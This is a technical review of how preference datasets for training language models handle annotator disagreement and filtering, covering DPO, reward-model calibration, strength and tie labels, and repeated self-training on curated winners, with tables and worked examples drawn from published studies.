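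Dominance filtering violates the theorem's assumption that the developer compares all pairs equally often, and it pushes the result toward plurality voting, which counts only first choices. Suppose three answers are each the favorite of a third of people, and a fourth is everyone's second choice. The fourth answer beats each of the others two thirds of the time, so its Borda count is 67%, compared with 44% for each of the favorites.

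But the fourth answer, which would be the best compromise, never wins a group, so the filter disadvantages it most. If the developer pairs the winner with each loser, the fourth answer gets the lowest score of the four. If the developer pairs the winner only with the worst loser, the fourth answer never appears in the data.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of human judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who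 considered it significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs to find the causes, of which a pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

In one case, people disagreed over two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long, and the other was 53. Disagreements about refusing requests were common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2.

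Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The exact shares are uncertain because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. Still, most contested pairs in the table seem to concern taste or the meaning of a question, and few seem to involve deep moral conflicts.

Developers may filter a dataset before releasing it. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their study.

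### How models score divided pairs

A reward model could signal disagreement by giving two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identify the pairs that sharply divide annotators. They measured the chance that a divided pair has a smaller gap than a pair on which annotators agree, so random guessing would give 50%. For ordinary reward models, the result was between 40% and 49%. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made almost no difference.

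In the same study, AI judges treated the two kinds of middle differently. The table gives the share of pairs for which an AI judge picked a winner rather than declaring a tie.

| Human judgments | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Annotators agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Annotators diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Annotators diverged sharply | 76.0% | 65.0% |

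On MultiPref, the judge often called a tie when people agreed there was one, but when people disagreed, it picked a winner as readily as when they agreed on one. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, though the judge again treated pairs that sharply divided people like pairs with a clear winner.

AI judges also tend to favor the same side. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Of the 50 prompts that Zhang and colleagues ranked as most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, 21 raised this question, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying response every time. A developer who uses such a judge to pick winners will therefore keep mostly complying responses, regardless of what people think.

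In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 25 human judgments for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed more, and also when responses were similar in quality.

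Some of that decline would happen even with a perfect scoring method. A correlation usually falls when the range of values shrinks, and responses of similar quality have similar average ratings. Responses that split opinion probably also have averages near the middle of the scale. The study is good evidence that model scores are less informative for these responses, but it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the way developers train the models.

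The evidence on majority labels and confidence comes from hate-speech detection. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 online posts. Three annotators labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and disagreed on nearly half. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels, one learned from soft labels, and one had a separate output for each annotator and averaged the results.

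| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence in errors between hateful and offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

The drop in accuracy on disputed posts is less alarming than it looks, because the test compares each prediction with the majority label. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three annotators split two to one, the majority label is "hateful" only 60% of the time. A model that always predicted the population's majority view would therefore score only 60% on posts like this.

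The majority-label and soft-label models were about equally accurate on disputed posts, but the majority-label model was more confident in its errors. This agrees with the earlier evidence that majority labels make reward models overconfident. It doesn't prove that the model is poorly calibrated, though, since even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors.

Muhumuza and colleagues warn that their evidence covers one boundary in one dataset with one family of models. They did not test reward models, and they describe the extension to preference training as a hypothesis.

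### What DPO does to minority opinions

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tested whether language models can reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. They took survey questions on global issues, with answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and used GPT-3.5 to turn them into short dialogues. In each training pair, they chose the preferred opinion in proportion to the survey results and the rejected opinion at random.

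During DPO training, the margins grew for the most common opinions. For the least common ones, they were negative and kept falling. Negative margins are not a failure in themselves, because a model with a single margin per pair has to favor the more common of two opinions, which makes the margin negative whenever someone prefers the other.

A better test is how closely the model's opinions match the survey. Yao and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For US opinions, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a distance of 0.12 after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses and 0.35 after DPO. DPO matched the survey less closely than fine-tuning did for all three countries and both models tested. The paper's own method, group distributional preference optimization, matched it more closely than either.

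The formulas from the earlier sections predict that DPO will exaggerate how common the majority opinion is. On one question, 56% of people thought the European Union was doing a somewhat good job on climate change, and 8% thought it was doing a very bad job. A model that matches the survey before DPO gives these opinions at odds of 7 to 1. Because the rejected opinions are random, the learned gap between the two is about log 7. With β at 1, DPO multiplies the starting odds by 7, making them 49 to 1, and a smaller β skews them further.

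The models were small and the dialogues were synthetic, although the researchers found a similar pattern with real movie reviews. For dominance filtering, the result suggests that if different people choose the winners, a model that imitates only the winning texts may preserve the variety of first choices better than one trained with DPO on winner-loser pairs. There may be little variety to preserve if one AI judge chooses all the winners.

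### Testing consensus filters

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a social chatbot, reports a direct test of a consensus filter. Three annotators judged which response in each pair was more engaging. The developers trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all labels including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. The table gives the accuracy of a reward model that compares two responses directly.

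| Training data | Accuracy on randomly chosen labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Filtering barely changed accuracy, and the results were similar for a reward model that scores one response at a time. Single labels are also cheaper, since a developer needs several judgments per pair to find the unanimous ones. *CharacterFlywheel* cautions that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. The test also didn't measure calibration or how the models handled the divided pairs.

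Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the level of agreement affects which qualities a reward model learns. They trained 13-billion-parameter reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one chosen at random. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set clearly produced the least accurate.

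Gooding and Mansoor then compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
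| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Training on high-agreement comparisons was best for factual consistency but worse than a mixture for coherence and relevance. A consensus filter may therefore favor qualities that are easy to agree on. But low agreement in this dataset could mean that people wanted different things or that the summaries were equally good, so the experiment can't show which kind of comparison caused the difference in results.

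### Should developers remove contested pairs?

The main argument for removing cases on which people disagree is that some apparent disagreement is error. Yeh and Li got better results after removing pairs whose labels conflicted with reward model scores, and so did Djuhera and colleagues, on almost all benchmarks. But people don't necessarily disagree about such pairs.

Careless annotators are a related problem. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies preferences from ordinary users, some of whom pay little attention. Its method estimates how attentive each user is and drops the least attentive users before DPO training. The best cutoff depended on the mix of users, because a loose cutoff let in bad labels and a strict one left too little data. One advantage of screening people instead of pairs is that it keeps disagreements between careful annotators.

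A developer may also prefer not to take sides, and giving an evenly split pair a single hard label favors one side arbitrarily. Leaving the pair out avoids this, although the model will still have whatever leaning it started with.

For similar reasons, Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. If these prompts stay in, a model that asks for clarification, or refuses whenever some people would want it to, loses points for a reasonable policy. The recommendation applies to tests more than to training, and someone still has to check separately how the model behaves on the removed prompts.

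The strongest argument against removing disputed cases is that it can delete a group's considered view. If a filter keeps only the cases on which three annotators agree, a view held by 20% of annotators makes up less than 2% of the surviving labels. The minority sometimes knows more than the majority. Muhumuza and colleagues cite research arguing that the majority can be systematically wrong about a hostile statement when few annotators belong to the group it targets.

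Removing these cases also leaves no examples of legitimately open questions. A model that sees only comparisons on which people agree has no direct evidence that they sometimes disagree, so it has less basis for asking what the user wants or presenting more than one view. This may do little immediate harm to an ordinary reward model, because such models failed to recognize pairs on which people disagreed even after training on every label. The harm is greater for methods that can use the disagreement, and for anyone who later receives the filtered dataset without the original votes.

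Model rankings may not reveal the loss. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the judgments of crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but produced identical rankings of six language models. The paper estimates an 86% chance that the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models.

### Telling error from disagreement

Whether removing a case is justified often depends on why annotators disagreed, which a vote count doesn't show. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide annotators' responses into four types and recommend treating each differently.

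| Type | What happened | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no real preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot, and it changes with the context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention | Fix the task or screen annotators |
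| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the annotator's values or tastes | Keep it and represent the disagreement |

To distinguish genuine preferences from other kinds of answers, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether people answer the same way at a different time, with different wording or with the options in a different order. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine preferences. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't imply that few preferences are genuine.

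Consistency checks can miss disagreements that come from an unclear question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be perfectly consistent.

HateXplain allows a different check, because annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. If disagreement came from careless reading, annotators who disagreed should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues found that when one annotator chose "hateful" and another "offensive", their highlights overlapped about as much as those of annotators who chose the same label. This suggests that annotators who disagreed often noticed the same words but judged them differently, although the researchers could not rule out noise with three annotators per post.

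*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* filters out a pair as contradictory if its labels reverse the recorded preference. It keeps disagreement about how good each response is, such as whether the worse one is normal or bad. This protects against labeling errors, but a rule based only on the direction of a preference can't distinguish those errors from cases in which people reasonably prefer different responses, so it could remove those cases too.

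Even screening out inconsistent annotators can change the values in the data. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent annotators may have been more careful, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

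## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own winners?

A model that repeatedly trains on its own winning responses gives better responses by the judge's standards, but also less varied ones. In theory, it ends up giving only the best responses it could already give at the start. It may still be able to rank the middling responses it no longer gives. No published experiment seems to have measured this ability before and after several rounds of winner-only training. The nearest evidence, from a single round, suggests that such training neither damages the ability nor improves it much.

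### How the output narrows

Midjourney, an image generator, produces four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if developers train a new model on such winners, collect the new model's winners, and repeat.

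In their analysis, a judge sees K responses from the current model and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, as in the Plackett-Luce model. The next model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly. If K is large and r(y) is the score of response y, then

new share of y = old share of y × e^r(y) / (average of e^r over the current output)

A response with score r becomes more common only if e^r is above the current average. Suppose the original model gives response A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0.

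| Round | A | B | C | Average score | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 28% | 61% | 11% | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 54% | 43% | 3% | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 0.6% | 1.76 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | 0.01% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

B gains slightly in the first round because its e^r of 2.72 is just above the average of 2.67. After that, the average rises above B's value, so B declines.

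Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest value of e^r)

The average score therefore keeps rising until all the remaining responses have the same score. It approaches the highest score available at the start, while the variance approaches zero, though the variance may not fall in every round. Responses that tie for best keep their original proportions, so the model may still give several different responses. Training this way can't produce a response that the original model never gives, however good that response would be.

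Each round also weakens the model's tie to its starting point. With large K, t rounds have the same effect as ideal reinforcement learning from the original model with β = 1/t. A smaller K slows the process, so with K = 2, A would reach only 15% after one round. A judge who always picks the best response speeds the process up. Three rounds of strict best-of-four selection are equivalent to taking the best of 64 original samples, which would raise A from 10% to 99.9%.

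The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can match any distribution. Real training has neither, but Ferbach and colleagues saw similar narrowing in an image generator that started from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 winners. When the score was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, airplanes became dominant within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, some classes still grew at the expense of others, although the score wasn't designed to favor any class.

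### Mixing the original data back in

Adding original data in every round prevents the collapse. If half of the training data come from the original distribution, the shares in the example settle at about 39% for A, 44% for B and 17% for C. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced while the average score still rose.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original if original data make up more than (K − 1)/K of the mixture, which is half for K = 2 and three quarters for K = 4. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that above the same threshold, the process settles on a single outcome that changes only slightly if the scores change slightly. A smaller share can be enough, since the example assumes a very large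 K and still settles when half the data are original.

Without original data, tiny differences in score can decide the final outcome. If two responses tie for best, each keeps its share indefinitely, but if one score is raised by 0.01, that response's share eventually approaches 100%. Starting from an even split, it would take about 460 rounds to reach 99%, so the effect matters little to a developer who runs only a few rounds.

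### When curators disagree

If different people pick the winners, more than one favorite can survive, but a compromise may be lost. Suppose 60% of people score A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the other 40% score them at 0, 1 and 2. B is then everyone's second choice, so no one picks it when all three are available.

Zhao and colleagues treat disagreement as random variation in the scores, drawn separately for each candidate. Repeated training then converges on the response with the highest average of e^score across people. This average is 4.83 for A, 3.56 for C and 2.72 for B, so the model ends up producing only A.

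That assumption amounts to having a different person score each candidate. In practice, one person often judges the whole batch, and the result is then different. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, provide a formula that keeps two groups of curators separate. They use it to study malicious curators, such as people whom a rival company recruits to pick bad outputs. If a fraction φ of curators use other scores q instead of r, then

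new share of y = old share of y × [ (1 − φ) e^r(y) / (average of e^r) + φ e^q(y) / (average of e^q) ]

With the 60–40 split, A settles at 63% and C at 37%. B still disappears because, once A and C dominate, its e^score of 2.7 is below the average for both the larger group (5.0) and the smaller group (3.4). *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes curating with several preferences to prevent collapse. In this example, this would preserve each group's favorite but not B, the response that everyone finds acceptable.

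If 20% of curators are malicious and reverse the true order, A rises from 10% to settle at 89%, and C settles at 11%. Wei and Zhang prove that the true average of e^r keeps rising if, among the model's current responses, malicious curators tend to favor ones that honest users also like. When the two groups' preferences conflict, this guarantee no longer holds, and adding original data isn't enough to restore it. The model can still improve without the guarantee, as it does in this example.

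People's preferences may also change in response to what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyzes this case. Preferences can drift and variety can collapse, and the paper again uses reference data to stabilize the process.

### Narrower output and weaker judgment

These theorems describe what a model produces. A model that almost never gives B or C might still score B above C.

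In the ideal case, the model's probabilities preserve the scores completely. After five rounds, B is about 15 times rarer than at the start, and C is about 2,300 times rarer. The second figure is e^5 times the first, which gives the correct gap of 1 per round between B and C. As with a single round of winners, recovering the gap requires the original model's probabilities, and it is possible only because the judge sometimes picks a worse response.

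Real training may not preserve such small probabilities accurately. By the fifth round, C makes up only one response in about 7,600, so a typical training set might contain few examples of it or none. Only experiments can show whether the model would still rank B above C.

The most direct test comes from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. The researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses from 2,540 preference pairs, and another on the full pairs with DPO. They then measured how often each copy assigned a higher probability to the better response in a new pair.

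| Test pairs | Before training | Chosen responses only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (373 pairs) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal (156 pairs) | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

Training on the chosen responses hardly improved the model's ranking. On the legal test, the model ranked three more pairs correctly. The researchers explain that training a model to imitate good responses can also make similar bad ones more likely.

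The test favors DPO because DPO trains almost the same quantity that the test measures. The test also uses raw probabilities, and dividing them by the original model's probabilities might reveal more of what the imitating model learned. The experiment covers one round of training on other models' responses and includes no separate results for middling responses.

*AgenticGen* (2026), a paper on video advertisements, found a similar difference. A model trained by imitation ranked 50.2% of pairs correctly, which is chance level, compared with 57.4% after DPO. However, the imitation data did not consist only of winners.

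Getting better at producing answers doesn't reliably make a model better at judging them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to solve math problems and tested whether they could tell if another model's solutions were correct. Their accuracy at judging barely changed for the smallest model (45.6% to 46.0%), fell for the middle one (59.8% to 55.2%) and rose for the largest (64.5% to 68.8%). This training used wrong answers as well as right ones, so winner-only data can't explain the changes. Training the models to judge solutions instead raised accuracy for all three, to between 62% and 70%.

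Studies of repeated self-training come closer to this loop, but they don't separate a model's ability to judge responses from its ability to generate them. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, trained models for ten rounds on responses the models had selected themselves. One model's accuracy on MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. Its "verifier" accuracy also rose, but this measures the quality of the responses the model selects, which can improve because the candidates are better, even if the model's judgment is not.

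*Mind the Gap* (2024) found that models with 7 to 72 billion parameters gained almost nothing from filtering their own math solutions after two or three rounds of training. The models may have become worse at judging solutions, or their solutions may have become so alike that even a perfect judge would gain little by choosing among them. The share of problems that the models solved at least once in many attempts fell over the rounds, which shows that their solutions did become less varied.

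### What losing responses add

Training on losing responses as well as winners slows the loss of variety and often gives better results. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested the two kinds of training separately. Models attempted 7,500 math problems eight times each, and were trained on only the correct attempts or only the incorrect ones.

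Training a 7-billion-parameter model on correct attempts improved its chance of solving a problem on the first try, but it did worse than the original model when given more than eight tries. The model trained on incorrect attempts matched or beat the original even with 256 tries. The results differ because rewarding a correct attempt raises the probability of each word in it and lowers that of every alternative, including words that would have led to a different correct solution. Penalizing an incorrect attempt instead moves probability from its words to the alternatives, with more going to those the model already favored.

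Later work confirms the effect on variety but not the strongest claim about negative training. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training only on correct responses reduces entropy, a measure of how varied the output is, and that training only on incorrect ones increases it. *EAPO* (2026) finds the same pattern on open-ended questions, where training only on positive responses brought limited improvement. But *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that the advantage of negative-only training holds only for certain models, and concludes that both kinds of response are essential.

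*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of the full loop on general chat. An 8-billion-parameter model generated and scored its own responses. One version then trained only on the best response to each prompt, while another trained with DPO on the best and worst responses as a pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

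| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response only | 8.7% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Best and worst, with DPO | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |

The winner-only version ended with a lower win rate than it started with. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model picked winners by its own scores and a different judge measured the win rate. Training on a limited sample could also have lowered the win rate.

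Losing responses don't always make much difference, however. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) ran five rounds of self-training on math. When the researchers kept every solution with a correct final answer, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 47.2%, then slipped to 46.2%. When they also checked the reasoning, accuracy reached 51.2%. Adding losing responses through DPO helped much less, raising accuracy only to 51.8%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO can behave almost exactly like imitation of the chosen responses when those stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the model in training.

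### A middle that is missing before filtering

If developers draw their next comparisons from the narrowed model, few middling responses may be left to compare, and keeping every comparison would not restore them. In the three-response example, the share of random pairs that match B with C falls from 36% at the start to 0.3% after three rounds and about one in 100,000 after five.

Even the contrast between the best and worst responses can fade. In the DPO version of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size. Using low-scoring responses from the original model as the rejected ones raised the final win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%. This restores the wide gap but not comparisons between middling responses. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning,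 where solutions that all follow the same strategy earn similar rewards and give the model less to learn from.

The narrowed output still ranges from better to worse, with responses in between. In practice, A would stand for many strong responses that differ slightly, and comparing them could teach a reward model useful distinctions near the top. It would teach much less about the weaker responses that the reward model may have to score on harder prompts or from another model. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that AI judges trained only on stronger or only on weaker responses adapted less evenly to older and newer models' responses than judges trained first on one kind and then on the other.

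## How can gradations be kept when data must be filtered?

A developer who has to filter responses can still keep many gradations by recording more than which response won, such as how much better the winner was, how good each response was on its own, and how the votes split. Some pipelines already collect this information and then discard it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers of Llama 3 asked annotators for four levels of preference, then merged the top two and dropped every pair in the other two levels.

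Researchers have tested the remedies below on ordinary preference data, but apparently not on data from which a dominance filter had removed the middle.

### One pair, three kinds of label

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. A hard label records only that A won, while a soft label records the 70%. A strength label records how much better an annotator thought A was, such as "slightly better". Its effect depends on how the developer converts those words into a loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual conversions and adds one that learns thresholds between the levels. In the table, σ is the logistic function and "gap" is A's score minus B's.

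| Label | Use in training | Target for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | −log σ(gap) | A wins 100% of the time, so the gap has no limit |
| Soft | Match a probability of 0.70 | A gap of 0.85 |
| "Slightly better" | Treat it as a 75% preference | A gap of 1.10 |
| "Slightly better" | Margin loss, −log σ(gap − 1) | No limit, with a stronger push until the gap is well above 1 |
| "Slightly better" | Scaled loss, −1 × log σ(gap) | No limit, but a third of the push that "much better" gets |
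| "Slightly better" | Learned thresholds, here 0.5 and 1.5 | A gap of 1.0, midway between them |

The margin loss exaggerates preferences even when the data include the dissenting votes. If 70% of annotators call A slightly better and 30% call B slightly better, the best-fitting gap is 1.43, which gives A an 81% chance of winning. The scaled loss gives the correct 70%, but if the 30% call B much better, it counts their votes three times as much, and A's chance falls to 44%. This lower figure may be a better guide to which response is worth more to people on average, but it no longer predicts how they would vote.

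How strongly people prefer an option is different from how many of them agree, and averaging their ratings can confuse the two. On a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better), suppose 70% of people rate A much better than B and 30% rate it much worse. The average is 1.2, which rounds to "slightly better", although nobody holds that view.

### Restoring the spacing

Strength labels suit winner-loser data because they let a model compare the losers indirectly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that if people strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, we can infer that B is better than C without comparing them. If a developer pairs the winner of four responses with each loser and annotators rate the gaps as 1, 2 and 3, the three pairs give the full order and the spacing. This doesn't help a developer who pairs the winner only with the worst loser, because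 the middle two responses never appear in the data.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much strength labels add. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then compared the two responses in each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the same prompts and responses to predict either the ratings (regression) or the comparisons (Bradley-Terry). The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

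| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no strength | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Strength labels improved accuracy with the scaled loss but not with the margin loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little if training uses all the information in the labels. Combining ratings and comparisons worked best, probably because each captures something the other misses. For example, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still leaned toward one of them in 45.5% of cases.

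The benefit largely disappeared when the researchers trained a language model directly on the pairs. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4% for ordinary DPO, 41.1% with the margin loss and 41.0% with the scaled loss, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The dataset is also filtered. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero and the 10% on which even these three judgments were far apart. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but removing disagreements raises such a measure almost by definition. A model can learn the difference between a slight and a strong preference from the remaining labels, but they offer little evidence about ties or contested pairs.

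Ties are valuable data. Liu and colleagues treat each level of preference as a probability, so that "better" means 100%, "slightly better" 75% and "the same" 50%, and train the reward model to match these probabilities. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Their theory assumes that the labels are right on average. If 70% of people prefer one response, for example, this would hold if 80% of annotators chose "slightly better" and 20% chose "the same". This is a strong assumption, because annotators don't know what share of the population agrees with them.

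With simulated labels, finer scales gave better results. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. Most of the gain came from adding a tie option, not from dividing preferences into degrees.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. They measured cross-entropy against the simulated preference probabilities. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.69.

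| Share of ties | Llama, cross-entropy | Llama, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma, cross-entropy | Gemma, RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

Without ties, both models were badly overconfident. Making a quarter of the pairs ties removed most of the overconfidence without reducing accuracy. Filters that drop close pairs remove this kind of example. The main weakness is that an existing reward model produced all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether ties labeled by humans would work as well.

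Afsharrad and colleagues avoid assigning a probability to each level. Their method places thresholds along the scale of score gaps and learns where they belong. The chance that an annotator picks a level with lower threshold t₁ and upper threshold t₂ is

σ(t₂ − gap) − σ(t₁ − gap)

Training lowers the negative logarithm of this probability. A "slightly better" label therefore shrinks the gap if it is too large, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss never does. The method needs only the strength labels, a few extra parameters, and a penalty on large thresholds. Without the penalty, doubling all the scores and thresholds would lower the loss once every gap lies in the right interval.

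On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact preference level, out of seven, for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. The best results from adding thresholds to an already trained reward model were 16.1% and 48.7%. Those baselines are weak. Always answering "tie" would come within one level about 55% of the time if the test pairs have the same mix as the HelpSteer2-Preference data, where 22% of pairs averaged to a tie and 33% to a slight preference.

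Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and tested them on two standard benchmarks, with mixed results. The best version of their method had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. They also report that the average size of the model's ranking errors on RewardBench was 0.5, compared with 3.8 under ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Part of that difference may reflect a smaller scale of scores, since the penalty on thresholds also discourages large scores.

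When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every training label by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The method is robust to such errors, but the result also suggests that RewardBench is a poor test of whether a model has learned the right spacing.

ResponseRank makes a weaker assumption about strength, namely that the signal puts comparisons in the right order. A developer sorts several comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, and training applies the Plackett-Luce model to their gaps, with a fixed gap of 0 in last place. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, the probability is

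e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)

If the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the probability is 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22, even though the preferred option still wins both comparisons. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

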